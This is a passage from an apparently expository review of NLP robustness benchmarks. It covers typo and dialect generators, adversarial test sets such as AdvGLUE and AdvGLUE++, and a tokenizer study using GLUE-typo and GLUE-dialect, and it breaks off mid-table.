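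Neither question tests whether the original answer still holds. Deleting one letter turns "an immortal performance" into "an immoral performance", which is grammatical and plausible and could get full marks on both scales, although the praise has become a complaint. "The fod was definitely wobth the wait" deserves a low mark for form, but its sentiment is still clear. TextFlint's automatic checks, which include the number of changed letters and a score for similarity of meaning, don't test whether the label is preserved either. That would require people who haven't seen the original to do the task on the altered text. The share of items on which they reach the original label would be the highest score a model could fairly be expected to achieve.

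Gui and colleagues' clearest scores for spelling noise are for named-entity recognition, in which a model marks the names of people, places and organizations. SpellingError cut the average F1 of ten models from 91.3 to 77.7. One version of BERT fell from 90.5 to 70.0, while Flair, which builds its representation of a word from single characters, fell only from 92.8 to 83.9. These losses are larger than the one or two points reported in VALUE for dialect, but the tasks are very different. A model that has to mark the exact words of a name depends on the form of every word, whereas a sentiment model can miss a word and still get the right answer from the rest.

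### KaziText: error rates from corrected writing

Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021) point out in *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts* that earlier generators set the amount of errors arbitrarily. To make the amount realistic, their program, KaziText, takes it from grammatical-error corpora, which are collections of texts in which annotators have marked and corrected each mistake. Most of the writers were learning the language, but some of the English and Czech texts are by native speakers.

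Each correction records the faulty words and their replacement. KaziText counts these corrections and runs them backwards, so that if learners often write "a" where the annotators put "the", the program will sometimes change "the" to "a". It sorts errors into eight kinds:

- missing accents and other diacritics
- wrong capitals
- misspellings, including real words such as "brake" for "break"
- wrong prefixes and suffixes
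- punctuation
- missing or extra spaces
- word order
- other common substitutions, such as "many" for "a lot of"

KaziText also measures how much the number of errors varies between sentences. When it alters a text, it draws an error rate for each sentence from the measured distribution and then applies the different kinds of error. Some sentences stay nearly clean and others get several mistakes, as in real writing, whereas TextFlint gives every sentence of the same length the same quota of errors. KaziText stores these measurements for each group of writers as a separate profile, which researchers can scale up or down.

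| Writers | Share of words and punctuation marks with an error |
|---|---|
| English, native students | 4.7% |
| English, learners (three collections) | 6.6%, 11.5% and 11.7% |
| Czech, native students | 5.8% |
| Czech, web discussions | 15.6% |
| Czech, learners | 22.1% |

TextFlint's default rate of 30% is about six times the error rate for native English students and more than twice the highest rate for learners of English. The gap for spelling alone is wider, because the corpora also count grammar and punctuation errors. People write essays more carefully than chat messages, and the Czech web discussions suggest that informal writing can have nearly three times as many errors. Even so, a drop in performance at TextFlint's defaults reflects unusually bad typing, so it doesn't measure the loss that an ordinary user would notice.

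In Náplava and colleagues' experiments, performance fell roughly in proportion to the share of altered words, up to the 30% they tested. Profiles with different mixtures of errors had similar effects when they altered the same share of words, and the team concludes that the amount of noise matters far more than the kind. There are exceptions, such as putting a whole text in lower case, which lowered a name-finding model's F1 by more than 30 points in both English and Czech because capitals help it find names.

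### Training on noise or correcting the input

A developer who expects misspelled input can train the model on a mixture of clean and noisy text, or use a separate program to correct the input before it reaches the model. Náplava and colleagues compared the two remedies on grammatical analysis, named-entity recognition and Czech-to-English translation. Outside this comparison, they trained BERT on four GLUE tasks (SST-2, QQP, STS-B and a smaller paraphrase task, MRPC) and describe testing it at various noise levels, but they report no scores for these tasks.

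On the three tasks compared, correcting the text first and training on noise both beat the ordinary model once the noise reached the level of the corpora, but both did worse than it on clean text. The error rate at which they began to help was at most about 5%, which is near the rate for native students. Correcting first worked better for grammatical analysis and named entities, where training data were scarce, while training on noise worked better for translation, which had a large model and far more data.

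The translation result also held for 2,223 Czech sentences that the team collected from users of a translation website. The ordinary model scored 43.3 BLEU on these sentences, and 50.9 after people had corrected them by hand. Training on noise raised the score on the uncorrected sentences to 47.0, closing about half the gap, while automatic correction raised it only to 44.1. Noise doesn't need to be realistic to help in training. Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) found in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* that training on mild random noise made translation systems much more robust to spelling mistakes without harming their performance on clean text.

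If the pattern carried over to GLUE, noise training would suit a task with a large training set, like MNLI, and correction would suit one with a small training set, like RTE. This is a guess based on other tasks, and today's large models may need neither method.

### MulTypo: typing errors by hand and key

MulTypo imitates typing on a physical keyboard in 12 languages. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, the team that built it describes a procedure based on studies of typing. The user chooses a typo rate τ, and for a text of n words the program makes about τ × n typos, one at a time:

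1. It picks a word w with probability √|w| / Σ√|w|, where |w| is the number of letters and the sum runs over all the words. Longer words attract more typos. In the restaurant review, "definitely" has about a 22% chance of getting the first typo, and "was" has about 12%.
2. It picks a position. The first letter has a weight of zero, the second has 0.1, and the weights rise evenly to 0.2 for the last letter, because people rarely get the start of a word wrong.
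3. It picks one of four edits. Insertion has a probability of 15.25%, and replacement, deletion and transposition have 28.25% each.
4. It halves the weight of the word it has just changed, which spreads the typos out, and starts again.

A replacement has to be a key next to the intended one in the same row. An insertion adds one of these neighboring keys after the intended one, as when a finger hits two keys at once. A transposition swaps two letters only if different hands normally type them, since this error happens when one hand gets ahead of the other. "Worth" can become "worht" but not "wotrh", because the left hand types both "r" and "t".

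The program never alters numbers, whether in digits or in words such as "three" and "million", because a typo that turned 15 into 16 would change the answer to an arithmetic problem. The team acknowledges that this makes the noise slightly less realistic. The rule covers any word that contains a listed string, so it probably also protects "weight", which contains "eight". It does not protect "more", "each" or "left", although changing these words can also change the answer to a word problem.

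To test realism, the team compared MulTypo with a baseline that makes the same four kinds of edit without regard to the keyboard. At least 15 people per language judged 30 altered sentences, half from each program, as natural or unnatural. In English, they judged an average of 10.0 of MulTypo's 15 sentences natural, and 4.8 of the baseline's. MulTypo did significantly better in all of the 12 languages except Arabic.

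However, the instructions gave participants some help by listing errors influenced by "the keyboard layout or adjacent keys" as an example of natural typos. Such errors are what distinguish MulTypo from the baseline. The test also included no typos made by people, so it is unknown how often participants would have accepted real ones as natural. Ten sentences out of 15 may be close to the best possible result, because the set included texts with typo rates of 40% and 70%, and participants found heavily altered text less natural whichever program had produced it.

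### Inference and arithmetic under typos

The MulTypo team tested 18 models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families. On XNLI, a multilingual version of the MNLI inference task, Qwen's average accuracy across languages barely changed at a typo rate of 10%, and OLMo's fell by less than 10 points even at 70%. Losses were larger on MGSM, a set of school arithmetic word problems, where the accuracy of the instruction-tuned Gemma models fell from around 48% to around 33% at a typo rate of 40%.

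The team suggests that corrupted words disrupt multi-step reasoning. A model that misreads who gave apples to whom will carry the mistake through the rest of its calculation. In an inference task, it only has to choose among three labels, and a few intact words may be enough for that.

Part of the contrast arises because a model that guesses gets about a third of inference items right but almost no arithmetic problems, so accuracy has less room to fall on inference. The table shows the contrast for one four-billion-parameter Gemma model, with results averaged over English, German, French and Hindi. It also compares MulTypo with random edits and with typos from Wikipedia's editing history.

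| Source of typos | Inference: 10% | 40% | 70% | Arithmetic: 10% | 40% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edits | 56.3 | 48.8 | 40.7 | 46.9 | 26.0 | 12.0 |
| Wikipedia edits | 57.7 | 50.2 | 38.8 | 53.3 | 36.2 | 16.4 |
| MulTypo | 55.8 | 49.3 | 43.2 | 53.8 | 42.7 | 38.8 |

Raising MulTypo's typo rate from 10% to 70% lowered the model's score by similar amounts on inference (12.6 points) and arithmetic (15.0 points). But the inference score fell from 22.5 points above chance to 9.9, so the model lost more than half of its real ability on that task. Its inference performance holds up well under light typos, but much of its apparent resistance to heavy ones comes from guessing.

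The choice of generator matters much more for arithmetic. At a typo rate of 70%, the model solves 38.8% of the problems with MulTypo's errors and 12.0% with random ones. If the other two methods also alter numbers, some of their typos will have changed the problems, and no model could be expected to find the listed answers. The Wikipedia edits also replace some words with others that have a different meaning. Since the typo rate in each column is the same, these figures seem to conflict with the conclusion from KaziText that the kind of error hardly matters.

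Across five tasks and three typo rates, the model scored highest with MulTypo's typos in 12 of 15 comparisons, although the MulTypo team describes its program's effects as generally lying between those of the other two. The team argues that models handle realistic errors better because their training data contained similar ones. That is plausible, but it suggests that the typos from Wikipedia, which people really made, would be the easiest of all.

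Typos lower scores least in English. At a typo rate of 10%, averaged over the tasks, Qwen's score in English fell from 62.3 to 58.8 and OLMo's from 57.5 to 55.8, while Gemma's rose by about a point. In Bengali, Qwen's score fell from 38.3 to 31.6. Since 10% is twice the error rate of native English students, ordinary typing errors in English probably lower these models' scores only slightly on average.

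### Why "colour" and "doin" are missing

All of these programs are built on the idea that the writer missed the right spelling, which is false for regional spellings like "colour" and deliberate ones like "doin". They also can't easily produce either form without modification. TextFlint's Typos never deletes a last letter, so it can't turn "doing" into "doin". Keyboard and Ocr replace characters one for one, so they can't change a word's length. MulTypo can delete the "g", but it can't turn "color" into "colour" in one step, because the key it inserts has to be next to the one just typed, and "u" is two keys away from "o".

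Someone who writes "colour" usually also writes "favourite" and "centre", and does so throughout a text. The generators change each word independently, so even one that occasionally produced "colour" would put it in one sentence and "color" in the next. This removes the regularity that could help a model adapt to the writer or recognize where the text comes from.

KaziText draws on real writing, but it counts only forms that annotators corrected. "Colour" would be left out if they accepted it, and "doin" would be counted as an error, like any accidental slip, if they corrected it. KaziText comes closest to deliberate variation in Czech, where people often omit diacritics on purpose in informal messages. Removing all diacritics from text in the style of web discussions lowered the translation system's score by about 10 BLEU points, so this ordinary habit can reduce a model's performance more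 than many genuine mistakes do.

Such habits may be the main source of unusual spelling in some places. In *Initial Normalization of User Generated Content*, Myrzakhmetov, Yessenbayev and Makazhanov attribute the noise in comments on Kazakhstani news sites mostly to users intentionally breaking spelling conventions.

A word list is the easiest of the four methods to adapt. TextFlint lets users supply their own list for SpellingError, so a researcher could fill it with British and American pairs. The researcher would still have to replace the default rate, because changing "color" in one place and leaving it in another reproduces the same problem. Each pair would also have to be checked in context, as VALUE's "rite church" showed.

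Scores on typos don't measure how well a model handles regional spelling. "Colour" is common in the text that models learn from, so it should be much easier than "colpr". "Doin" is rarer, but unlike a random string, it recurs in song lyrics, dialogue and messages. Remedies for typos don't suit dialect either. A program that corrects text before it reaches the model would turn "doin" into "doing" and might well add a verb to "she at work", removing evidence that an authorship task relies on.

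## AdvGLUE: typos selected because they make models fail

TextFlint, KaziText and MulTypo generate typos without using the model being tested. Their scores therefore measure average-case performance, or how well a model handles the typos a generator typically produces. In a worst-case test, a program tries many edits to the same text, checks the model's answer after each one, and keeps an edit that makes the answer wrong. The resulting texts are called adversarial examples.

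For an item (x, y) and a model f, an average-case test estimates how often f(x + δ) ≠ y when the edit δ is drawn at random. A worst-case test checks whether any δ in a permitted set C gives f(x + δ) ≠ y. Suppose there are 50 plausible typos that could be added to a film review, and only one of them makes a model mislabel it. A typo chosen at random causes an error 2% of the time, but a search through all 50 always finds the one that does. On a test made up of such reviews, the model scores 98% with random typos and 0% with worst-case typos.

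The worst-case figure matters for spam filters and content moderation, because people who disguise words to get past a filter can keep trying until something works. It matters less for questions typed in a hurry, where the typos are accidental.

### From candidate edits to test items

The best-known worst-case version of GLUE is AdvGLUE, which Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built from SST-2, QQP, QNLI, RTE and MNLI. (The lead author is not the Wang who led the work on GLUE.) They left out CoLA because it had no well-defined automatic attacks. For typos and other automatic rewrites, the procedure had four steps:

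1. A program searched for an edit that turned a right answer into a wrong one. It did this against three models trained on GLUE: BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models.
2. The team kept an edit only if it transferred, meaning that it also fooled the other two models.
3. They discarded texts in which more than 15% of the words had changed. (For edits to whole sentences, they used a measure of similarity in meaning instead.)
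4. Five people judged each remaining item. It stayed in the benchmark if at least four agreed on a label and that label was the original one.

Some of the remaining typos look harmless. Changing "matching" to "mathcing" switched all three models' predictions from entailment to contradiction, and changing "bubble" to "bybble" switched the predicted sentiment of a review from positive to negative.

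An overall AdvGLUE score mostly measures things other than spelling, because typos account for only 933 of the 4,978 test items. The others replace words with near-synonyms, rearrange sentences, add distractions such as "and true is true", or come from earlier collections of hard questions. The 1,760 items with distractions or from earlier collections skipped the filters and the judges because Wang and colleagues considered them already valid.

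### Why nine edits in ten were thrown out

AdvGLUE excludes about 90% of the candidate edits. In their summary, Wang and colleagues attribute this to edits that changed the meaning or misled human annotators, but their detailed figures show something different. The table gives the percentage of candidate typo edits rejected at each stage.

| Task | Did not transfer | Too many words changed | Judges disagreed | Judges chose another label | Total rejected |
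|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 64.9 | 22.4 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 90.0 |
| QNLI | 59.2 | 25.3 | 6.8 | 1.5 | 92.9 |
| QQP | 55.1 | 26.5 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 89.9 |
| MNLI | 42.6 | 37.7 | 5.5 | 1.3 | 87.1 |
| RTE | 42.0 | 42.2 | 3.6 | 0.6 | 88.3 |

Automatic filters removed most edits before any person saw them. If an edit didn't transfer, at least one model still answered correctly, which if anything suggests that the text was still clear. Exceeding the 15% cap on changed words is also weak evidence about clarity, since a single typo in a six-word review changes 17% of the words and would disqualify it. Only the judges' rejections are evidence that a text had become unclear or wrong. They make up 3% to 8% of the candidate typo edits, and 10% to 14% of all the automatic word-level edits together.

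The judges saw few of the candidates, though, and rejected 22% of the typo items they saw for SST-2, 35% for MNLI and 54% for QNLI. They would have rejected some of these items even without the typos. When Wang and colleagues gave the judges 100 unaltered items per task, the majority vote matched GLUE's label only 85% to 95% of the time. Models are probably also easiest to mislead on items that were borderline from the start, so the search would tend to select those items.

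Despite these complications, human judging addresses a problem that TextFlint's plausibility ratings left open, because the judges do the task itself. The judges agreed with one another more on typo items than on items with most other kinds of edit. On the items that were kept, a randomly chosen judge matched the majority 85% to 97% of the time, but that range is high partly because the team kept only items on which at least four in five judges agreed.

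Some errors got through. In one printed QQP item, the original questions asked about learning a martial art at 26 and at 24, so the label was "not duplicate". After the rewrite, both questions mention 24 but the label is unchanged, so a model that answers "duplicate" is marked wrong.

### Scores below chance

The table shows how the large versions of six models did in 2021. All of them were trained on ordinary GLUE data.

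| Model | GLUE average | AdvGLUE average | AdvGLUE, typos only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 | 32.0 |
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 | 45.1 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 | 57.2 |
| T5 | 90.4 | 56.8 | 67.9 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 | 67.6 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 | 74.9 |

ELECTRA had the highest GLUE score, 93.16, but scored 41.69 on AdvGLUE. BERT scored below chance on every task. Guessing would get about half of the items right on four of the tasks and a third on MNLI.

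The three models used in the search score zero on the typo items because the benchmark excludes any item that one of them answered correctly. Random guessing between two labels would still get about half of the items right, because the selection did not depend on those guesses. A new model scores lower the more its mistakes overlap with those of the three models.

Many of the mistakes seem to depend on the particular training run. Wang and colleagues trained the BERT and RoBERTa in the table with different random seeds from the copies used in the search. The new RoBERTa got 57.2% of the typo items right, although the old RoBERTa and the ensemble had got every one of them wrong. Training methods designed to make models robust hardly helped. The best of the three that the team tried on RoBERTa scored 58.0% on typos.

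Not all of the effect is accidental. ELECTRA was not used in the search but scored only 23.0% on RTE, where guessing gives 50%. The team reasonably takes this as a sign that different models share weaknesses, though that score covers every kind of edit, not just typos.

These figures don't measure the error rate for ordinary users, because the typos were selected for making models fail. A model that fails on only one typo in 100 would still score zero on a collection of just those failures. The search's success rate partly shows how often typos cause errors. Depending on the task, the search found a typo that made the model fail for 58% to 88% of the items the model had answered correctly. Counting only typos that passed every filter, the share was 6% to 10%. The rate for random typos could be much lower, because the search was looking for typos that cause errors.

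AdvGLUE includes 747 items that come from the collections of hard questions and have no GLUE original, so the 51-point gap for ELECTRA isn't a drop on matched items either.

### New models, new searches

*DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad test of GPT models, shows how quickly a worst-case test becomes outdated. It reports that, without any training on the tasks, GPT-4 got 78.2% of AdvGLUE items right, compared with 87.6% of the matching clean items. The best model on AdvGLUE's public ranking scored higher on clean text (92.7%) but only 65.8% on AdvGLUE. Typos misled GPT-4 in 9.4% of cases, less often than any other automatic edit. That is below its 12.4% error rate on the clean items, so the typos may have barely affected its accuracy.

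GPT-4 may have done well on AdvGLUE because it is better at reading typos, or because it makes different mistakes from BERT and RoBERTa. Wang and colleagues had discussed the second possibility as an objection and believed that keeping only transferable edits answered it. *DecodingTrust* tested it by running new searches against three open chat models, Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna. GPT-4 scored 55.6%, 59.0% and 63.3% on the resulting items, called AdvGLUE++. Its good result on AdvGLUE therefore depended partly on which models the items had been selected against.

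The new items may also have less accurate labels. GPT-4 scored 23.1% on the QQP items made against Alpaca, far below chance, but 92.2% on AdvGLUE's QQP items. Swapping one word for a near-synonym can easily change whether two questions mean the same thing. Results from newer models strengthen this suspicion. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026), a safety and security test of more than 120 models, used both benchmarks. The averages below weight the five tasks equally.

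| Model | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE++ | RTE in AdvGLUE | RTE in AdvGLUE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85.4 | 68.9 | 90.1 | 52.8 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 83.3 | 67.1 | 87.7 | 57.7 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 80.2 | 60.5 | 96.3 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 79.2 | 64.0 | 90.1 | 52.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.1 | 51.1 | 88.9 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 70.0 | 60.2 | 84.0 | 42.2 |

On RTE in AdvGLUE++, all 20 models with published results score between 42% and 58%, close to chance, even though each scores at least 77% on the AdvGLUE version. Models that differ this much in size and training are unlikely to all fail this badly because of small edits. Wrong labels are a simpler explanation, and having people do the task on those items could determine whether it is correct.

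Deniz and colleagues call AdvGLUE the "clean" condition, but both sets are adversarial and they report no scores on ordinary GLUE, so the results don't show how many of the 14.6 points Gemini misses on AdvGLUE are due to the edits. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), a study of compressed models, avoids this problem by measuring the drop from each clean GLUE item to its AdvGLUE++ version. The AdvGLUE scores in the table come from only 576 items, 81 of them for RTE. These items are probably from the part of AdvGLUE that has been public since 2021, so the models may have seen them in training. The team tested smaller, cheaper proprietary models in late 2025, and stronger models may well do better.

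In *aiXamine*, Llama 3.1 8B scores 56.9 on the two benchmarks combined, but a version trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scores 2.6. This version probably rarely gave an answer in a form the scoring program could recognize, since guessing would give about 47 and nobody selected these items to fool this model. Deniz and colleagues instead argue that the training made the model brittle, and they show that its internal representations of 50 adversarial texts differ greatly from the original model's.

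### Searching for a bad instruction

*PromptRobust* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) alters the instruction, such as a request to classify a review as positive or negative, and leaves the test items unchanged. It searches for the edit that most lowers the model's score across a whole set of items. A single typo in the instruction can therefore change the model's answers to many items, whereas a typo in a review affects only the answer for that review.

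The team produced 4,788 altered instructions for 13 datasets. The two typo methods caused average relative drops of 21% and 17%, and the two that replace whole words caused drops of 31% and 33%. Results varied widely between instructions. Adding three worked examples to the instruction reduced the average drop across all kinds of edit from about a third to about a fifth, perhaps because the model could infer the task from the examples.

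GPT-4's average drop was 8%, against 18% for ChatGPT and 69% for Vicuna. However, searching for edits that made GPT-4 fail was too expensive, so the team tested it on the instructions that had fooled ChatGPT. Its 8% therefore measures how well ChatGPT's edits transfer to GPT-4, while the other models were tested on edits chosen because they made those models fail.

Zhu and colleagues say they want to simulate mistakes that users might naturally make, and at least 85% of the people they asked found the altered instructions acceptable. But the search selects the most harmful typos it can find, which aren't necessarily typical, so the average drop is larger than users' own typos would cause.

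*Brittlebench* (2026) falls between the two kinds of test. It applies several fixed alterations to multiple-choice questions and reports the largest drop in score within each group of alterations, without searching for the worst edit to each question. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5 loses about as much from word-level changes as open models do. The largest drop still overstates the average one, partly by chance.

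Random typos can still hurt recent models on harder tasks. In *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), typos at a 5% level lowered GPT-5-thinking-nano's accuracy from 91.3% to 86.5%, even though its written reasoning usually suggested that it had noticed them. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's score by 14.7 points in its thinking mode, 1.6 times the drop with reasoning turned off. GPT-4, a much older model, got about nine in ten of AdvGLUE's typo items right. The tasks probably explain the difference, since the MulTypo team also found larger losses on arithmetic than on inference.

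## GLUE-typo and GLUE-dialect, with companion tests of sensitivity

Every benchmark described so far rewards a model for keeping its answer when the form of a text changes. Wegmann and colleagues, who drew the contrast between robustness and sensitivity, tested the same models for both. To test robustness, they made a misspelled version of GLUE (GLUE-typo) and a dialect version (GLUE-dialect). They tested sensitivity with five tasks in which the right answer depends on form, such as deciding whether the same person wrote two texts.

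Wegmann and colleagues trained twelve small language models with different tokenizers to find out whether one kind of tokenizer suits both kinds of task, not to rank existing models. The scores in the tables come from their preprint of February 2025, and they published a revised version that July.

### One pair of questions in three versions

The printed example is a pair from QQP, and the answer is "duplicate" in all three versions.

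| Version | One question | The other question |
|---|---|---|
| GLUE | How do I hire an ethical hacker? | Where can I find ethical hackers? |
| GLUE-typo | Hjw fo I hie an ehtical hacker? | Wher're cacn I fien ethical hackprs? |
| GLUE-dialect | How do I hire me an ethical hacker? | Where can I find me ethical hackers? |

Wegmann and colleagues used TextFlint to add typos through random character swaps and a list of common misspellings, but the preprint gives no error rate. The example has four altered words in each question. TextFlint would produce that number if it ran two transformations at its default rate of 30%, because each would change two words in a question this short. The match isn't perfect, since TextFlint normally skips words as common as "do". Errors appear in 8 of the example's 13 words (62%). If the example is typical, GLUE-typo tests far more frequent misspelling than that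 of native English students, who make about one error in every 20 words.

The dialect version changes the text much less. Multi-VALUE only added "me" to each question. For each item, Wegmann and colleagues picked a dialect at random from Appalachian English, Chicano English, Colloquial Singapore English, Indian English and urban AAE. Both questions here contain the same construction, so the two texts of a pair apparently get the same dialect. That probably makes the task easier, because the questions keep the words they had in common and the added words match too.

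A larger drop on GLUE-typo than on GLUE-dialect doesn't show that typos are harder for a model than dialect, because GLUE-typo changes most of the words in the example, while GLUE-dialect adds one word to each question.

Because the dialect is chosen at random, one score also covers five varieties. When Ziems and colleagues tested BERT on questions in the same five, Singapore English accounted for half of the combined loss. A GLUE-dialect score could hide equally large differences between dialects.

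### Why only four tasks are left

Wegmann and colleagues planned to use the eight GLUE tasks that BERT's developers had used to test their model. They dropped CoLA because its answers depend on grammatical form, a dependence that distorted the GLUE averages in Held and colleagues' adapter study. They dropped STS-B because its answers are numbers and they wanted tasks with fixed labels.

They removed two more tasks after seeing results. RTE scores had a standard deviation of four points, too much to compare models trained only once each. On MRPC, a small paraphrase task, the choice of tokenizer made almost no difference, even with a vocabulary of 500 tokens. That left SST-2, QQP, MNLI and QNLI, which each have at least 67,000 training items.

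Dropping RTE makes the comparison more reliable. Dropping MRPC is harder to defend, because a task on which tokenizers make no difference is evidence about how much they matter. Wegmann and colleagues also cite MRPC's small training set as a reason to drop it, but the remaining tasks may still slightly exaggerate the typical effect of a tokenizer.

### Twelve tokenizers

Byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary by merging pieces of text that often occur together. Wegmann and colleagues varied three settings.

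| Setting | Options |
|---|---|
| Text that the tokenizer learns its vocabulary from | medical abstracts, Wikipedia, Twitter, or a mixture |
| Pre-tokenizer | none; each space separate; spaces attached to words; Llama 3's; GPT-2's |
| Vocabulary size | 500; 4,000; 32,000; 64,000; 128,000 |

A pre-tokenizer cuts text into word-like units before merging. It might cut "I'm fine." into "I", "'m", "fine" and a full stop. Merges can't cross these boundaries, so no token can contain parts of two units. Without a pre-tokenizer, a common phrase such as "in this case" can become one token. GPT-2's pre-tokenizer keeps letters, digits and punctuation apart, so "b4" for "before" is always at least two tokens. Llama 3's is slightly looser and allows one punctuation mark at the start of a word, so "'all", the second part of "y'all", can be one token.

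The standard tokenizer in the experiment used GPT-2's pre-tokenizer and learned 32,000 tokens from a mixture of about 1.5 billion words, including Reddit posts, fan fiction, news, product reviews, mailing lists, video transcripts and computer code. The other eleven tokenizers each differ from it in one setting.

For each tokenizer, the team pre-trained a BERT-base model from random weights on 750 million tokens of the same mixture, then trained it further on each task. Pre-training took less than 15 hours of processor time per model. The original BERT was trained on 40 passes over 3.3 billion words, well over a hundred times as much text. These models are therefore weak by 2018 standards, but they are useful for comparison with each other.

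### Did the models learn the tasks from clean text?

What a GLUE-typo score measures depends on whether the models were trained for the task on the original texts or on misspelled ones. If they were trained on the original texts, the score measures how well they handle forms absent from their task training, as in VALUE. If they were trained on misspelled texts, it measures how well they can learn the task from them, and any remaining drop reflects difficulty that the training didn't remove.

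Wegmann and colleagues list the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and other settings in the preprint, but they don't specify whether the training texts were original or rewritten. Original text is the safer assumption because it is the usual design, and the size of the dialect loss weakly supports it. The standard model scored 2.0 points lower on GLUE-dialect than on GLUE. In VALUE, RoBERTa lost an average of 1.5 points on the same four tasks after training on SAE alone, and 0.6 points after training on both SAE and AAE. The 2.0-point loss is closer to what training on original text would produce, but the two studies used different models and different rules.

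### A smaller drop from a worse model

The table shows average scores on the four tasks. Each row after the first changes one setting of the standard tokenizer.

| Tokenizer | Original | Typo | Drop | Dialect | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 81.7 | 68.4 | 13.3 | 79.7 | 2.0 |
| 500 tokens | 78.5 | 71.6 | 6.9 | 76.6 | 1.9 |
| 4,000 tokens | 80.1 | 69.8 | 10.3 | 78.2 | 1.9 |
| 64,000 tokens | 81.2 | 68.3 | 12.9 | 79.4 | 1.8 |
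| 128,000 tokens | 81.4 | 67.4 | 14.0 | 79.6 | 1.8 |
| No pre-tokenizer | 73.4 | 61.7 | 11.7 | 69.8 | 3.6 |
| Each space separate | 80.3 | 67.7 | 12.6 | 79.0 | 1.3 |
| Spaces attached to words | 80.9 | 68.9 | 12.0 | 78.8 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3's pre-tokenizer | 81.1 | 68.0 | 13.1 | 79.0 | 2.1 |

Typos lower the score of the model without a pre-tokenizer by 11.7 points and that of the standard model by 13.3, so the model without a pre-tokenizer is more robust as measured by the drop in score. But it scores 61.7 on the misspelled text, 6.7 points below the standard model, so the standard model is the better choice for processing misspelled text.

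Measuring the drop as a share of each model's margin above chance corrects the ranking. If the four scores are all accuracies, guessing would average about 46, since three of the tasks have two labels and MNLI has three. The standard model is then 35.9 points above chance on clean text and loses 37% of that margin on typos, while the model without a pre-tokenizer is only 27.6 points above chance and loses 42% of its margin. Dividing by the original score doesn't correct the ranking, because the relative drop is still smaller without a pre-tokenizer (15.9%) than for the standard model (16.3%).

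The model with a 500-token vocabulary also has a small drop, but it scores 71.6 on misspelled text, the highest of all twelve models. It reads most words in short pieces, so one wrong letter changes only the pieces around it. With a large vocabulary, a familiar word may be a single token, and a typo replaces it with several fragments that the model has rarely seen together.

Compared with the standard model, the model with a vocabulary of 500 tokens scores 3.2 points higher on misspelled text, but 3.2 lower on clean text and 3.1 lower on dialect. Because the gain on misspelled text equals the loss on clean text, a developer with a mix of the two would benefit from the small vocabulary only if more than half of the texts were as badly misspelled as GLUE-typo.

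The tokenizer's training text hardly affected scores on these tasks. On misspelled text, the model with a tokenizer trained on Twitter scored 68.7 and the model with one trained on edited medical abstracts scored 68.9, although one might expect Twitter data to help with typos.

### Items that the dialect program left unchanged

Multi-VALUE is strict about input formatting and failed on 3% to 18% of items, depending on the task. Wegmann and colleagues kept the original text for these items, which therefore don't contribute to the measured drop in performance, because a model gives the same answer to the same text.

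Let u be the unchanged share and d the observed drop. If the average drop on the changed items is c, then:

d = (1 − u) × c + u × 0, so c = d / (1 − u)

For the standard model, d is 2.0 points. If 3% of the items in every task had stayed the same, the drop on the changed items would be 2.0 / 0.97, or 2.1 points. If 18% had, it would be 2.0 / 0.82, or 2.4 points. The true average should lie between these figures, unless scores rose on some tasks. Failed transformations therefore explain little of the difference between the dialect and typo results.

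The program can also run without an error and find nothing to change. It altered only 21.6% of the CoQA questions for Chicano English, one of the five varieties used here. The share should be higher for GLUE, whose texts are mostly longer and contain more that the program can change, but Wegmann and colleagues don't report it. If a quarter of all items stayed the same for either reason, the drop on the changed items would be 2.7 points.

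This correction is valid only if the same model was tested on both versions. Separate models trained on the original and rewritten text could have given different answers even to identical items. The result also applies only to texts that the program could handle. Texts with odd formatting may be harder or easier than the rest, and all of SST-2 is oddly formatted, with lower-case sentences and spaces around the punctuation.

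### Five tasks where the answer depends on form

For the other half of the experiment, the team needed tasks that a model can't solve by meaning alone.

| Task | What the model has to decide | Training items | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorship verification | whether one person wrote two texts | 40,800 | accuracy |
| Author change | whether the author changes between two paragraphs | 18,000 | accuracy |
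| Register | which of eight kinds of web text it is reading, such as lyrics, opinion or instructions | 30,000 | accuracy |
| Learner errors | which of 27 kinds of error a sentence contains, if any | about 21,600 | F1 |
| Dialect | whether a GLUE text is in SAE or one of the five dialects | 50,000 | F1 |

Wegmann and colleagues assembled the authorship data from reviews, fan fiction, mailing lists, news, Reddit and other sources. In training, the model learns to give similar vectors to two texts by the same author. It labels two texts "same author" when the cosine similarity of their vectors is above a cutoff, which the team chose on separate data.

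Such a model can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with language. Two texts by the same author may share a subject, or technical traces such as the way a website stores apostrophes or spaces. The author-change data, from a 2024 competition, exclude more of these shortcuts by using consecutive Reddit paragraphs on one topic, with links, emojis, formatting and extra spaces removed. The standard model scored 82.7 on authorship and 64.9 on author change. Guessing would score about 50 on both, so the model loses most of its advantage over guessing on the more controlled task, though the two tasks also differ in the length and source of their texts.

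The team had also considered predicting a writer's age or location, but rejected both tasks because simple classifiers relied heavily on content words. For example, a model could correctly guess that someone who mentions Glasgow lives there without detecting any features of Scottish English.

The next table gives the results, again with one setting changed in each row.

| Tokenizer | Authorship | Author change | Register | Learner errors | Dialect | Mean |
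|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.7 | 64.9 | 57.9 | 21.7 | 88.8 | 63.2 |
| 500 tokens | 79.2 | 62.7 | 51.6 | 14.1 | 58.7 (probably 85.9) | 58.7 |
| 4,000 tokens | 81.9 | 67.8 | 56.2 | 15.2 | 88.2 | 61.9 |
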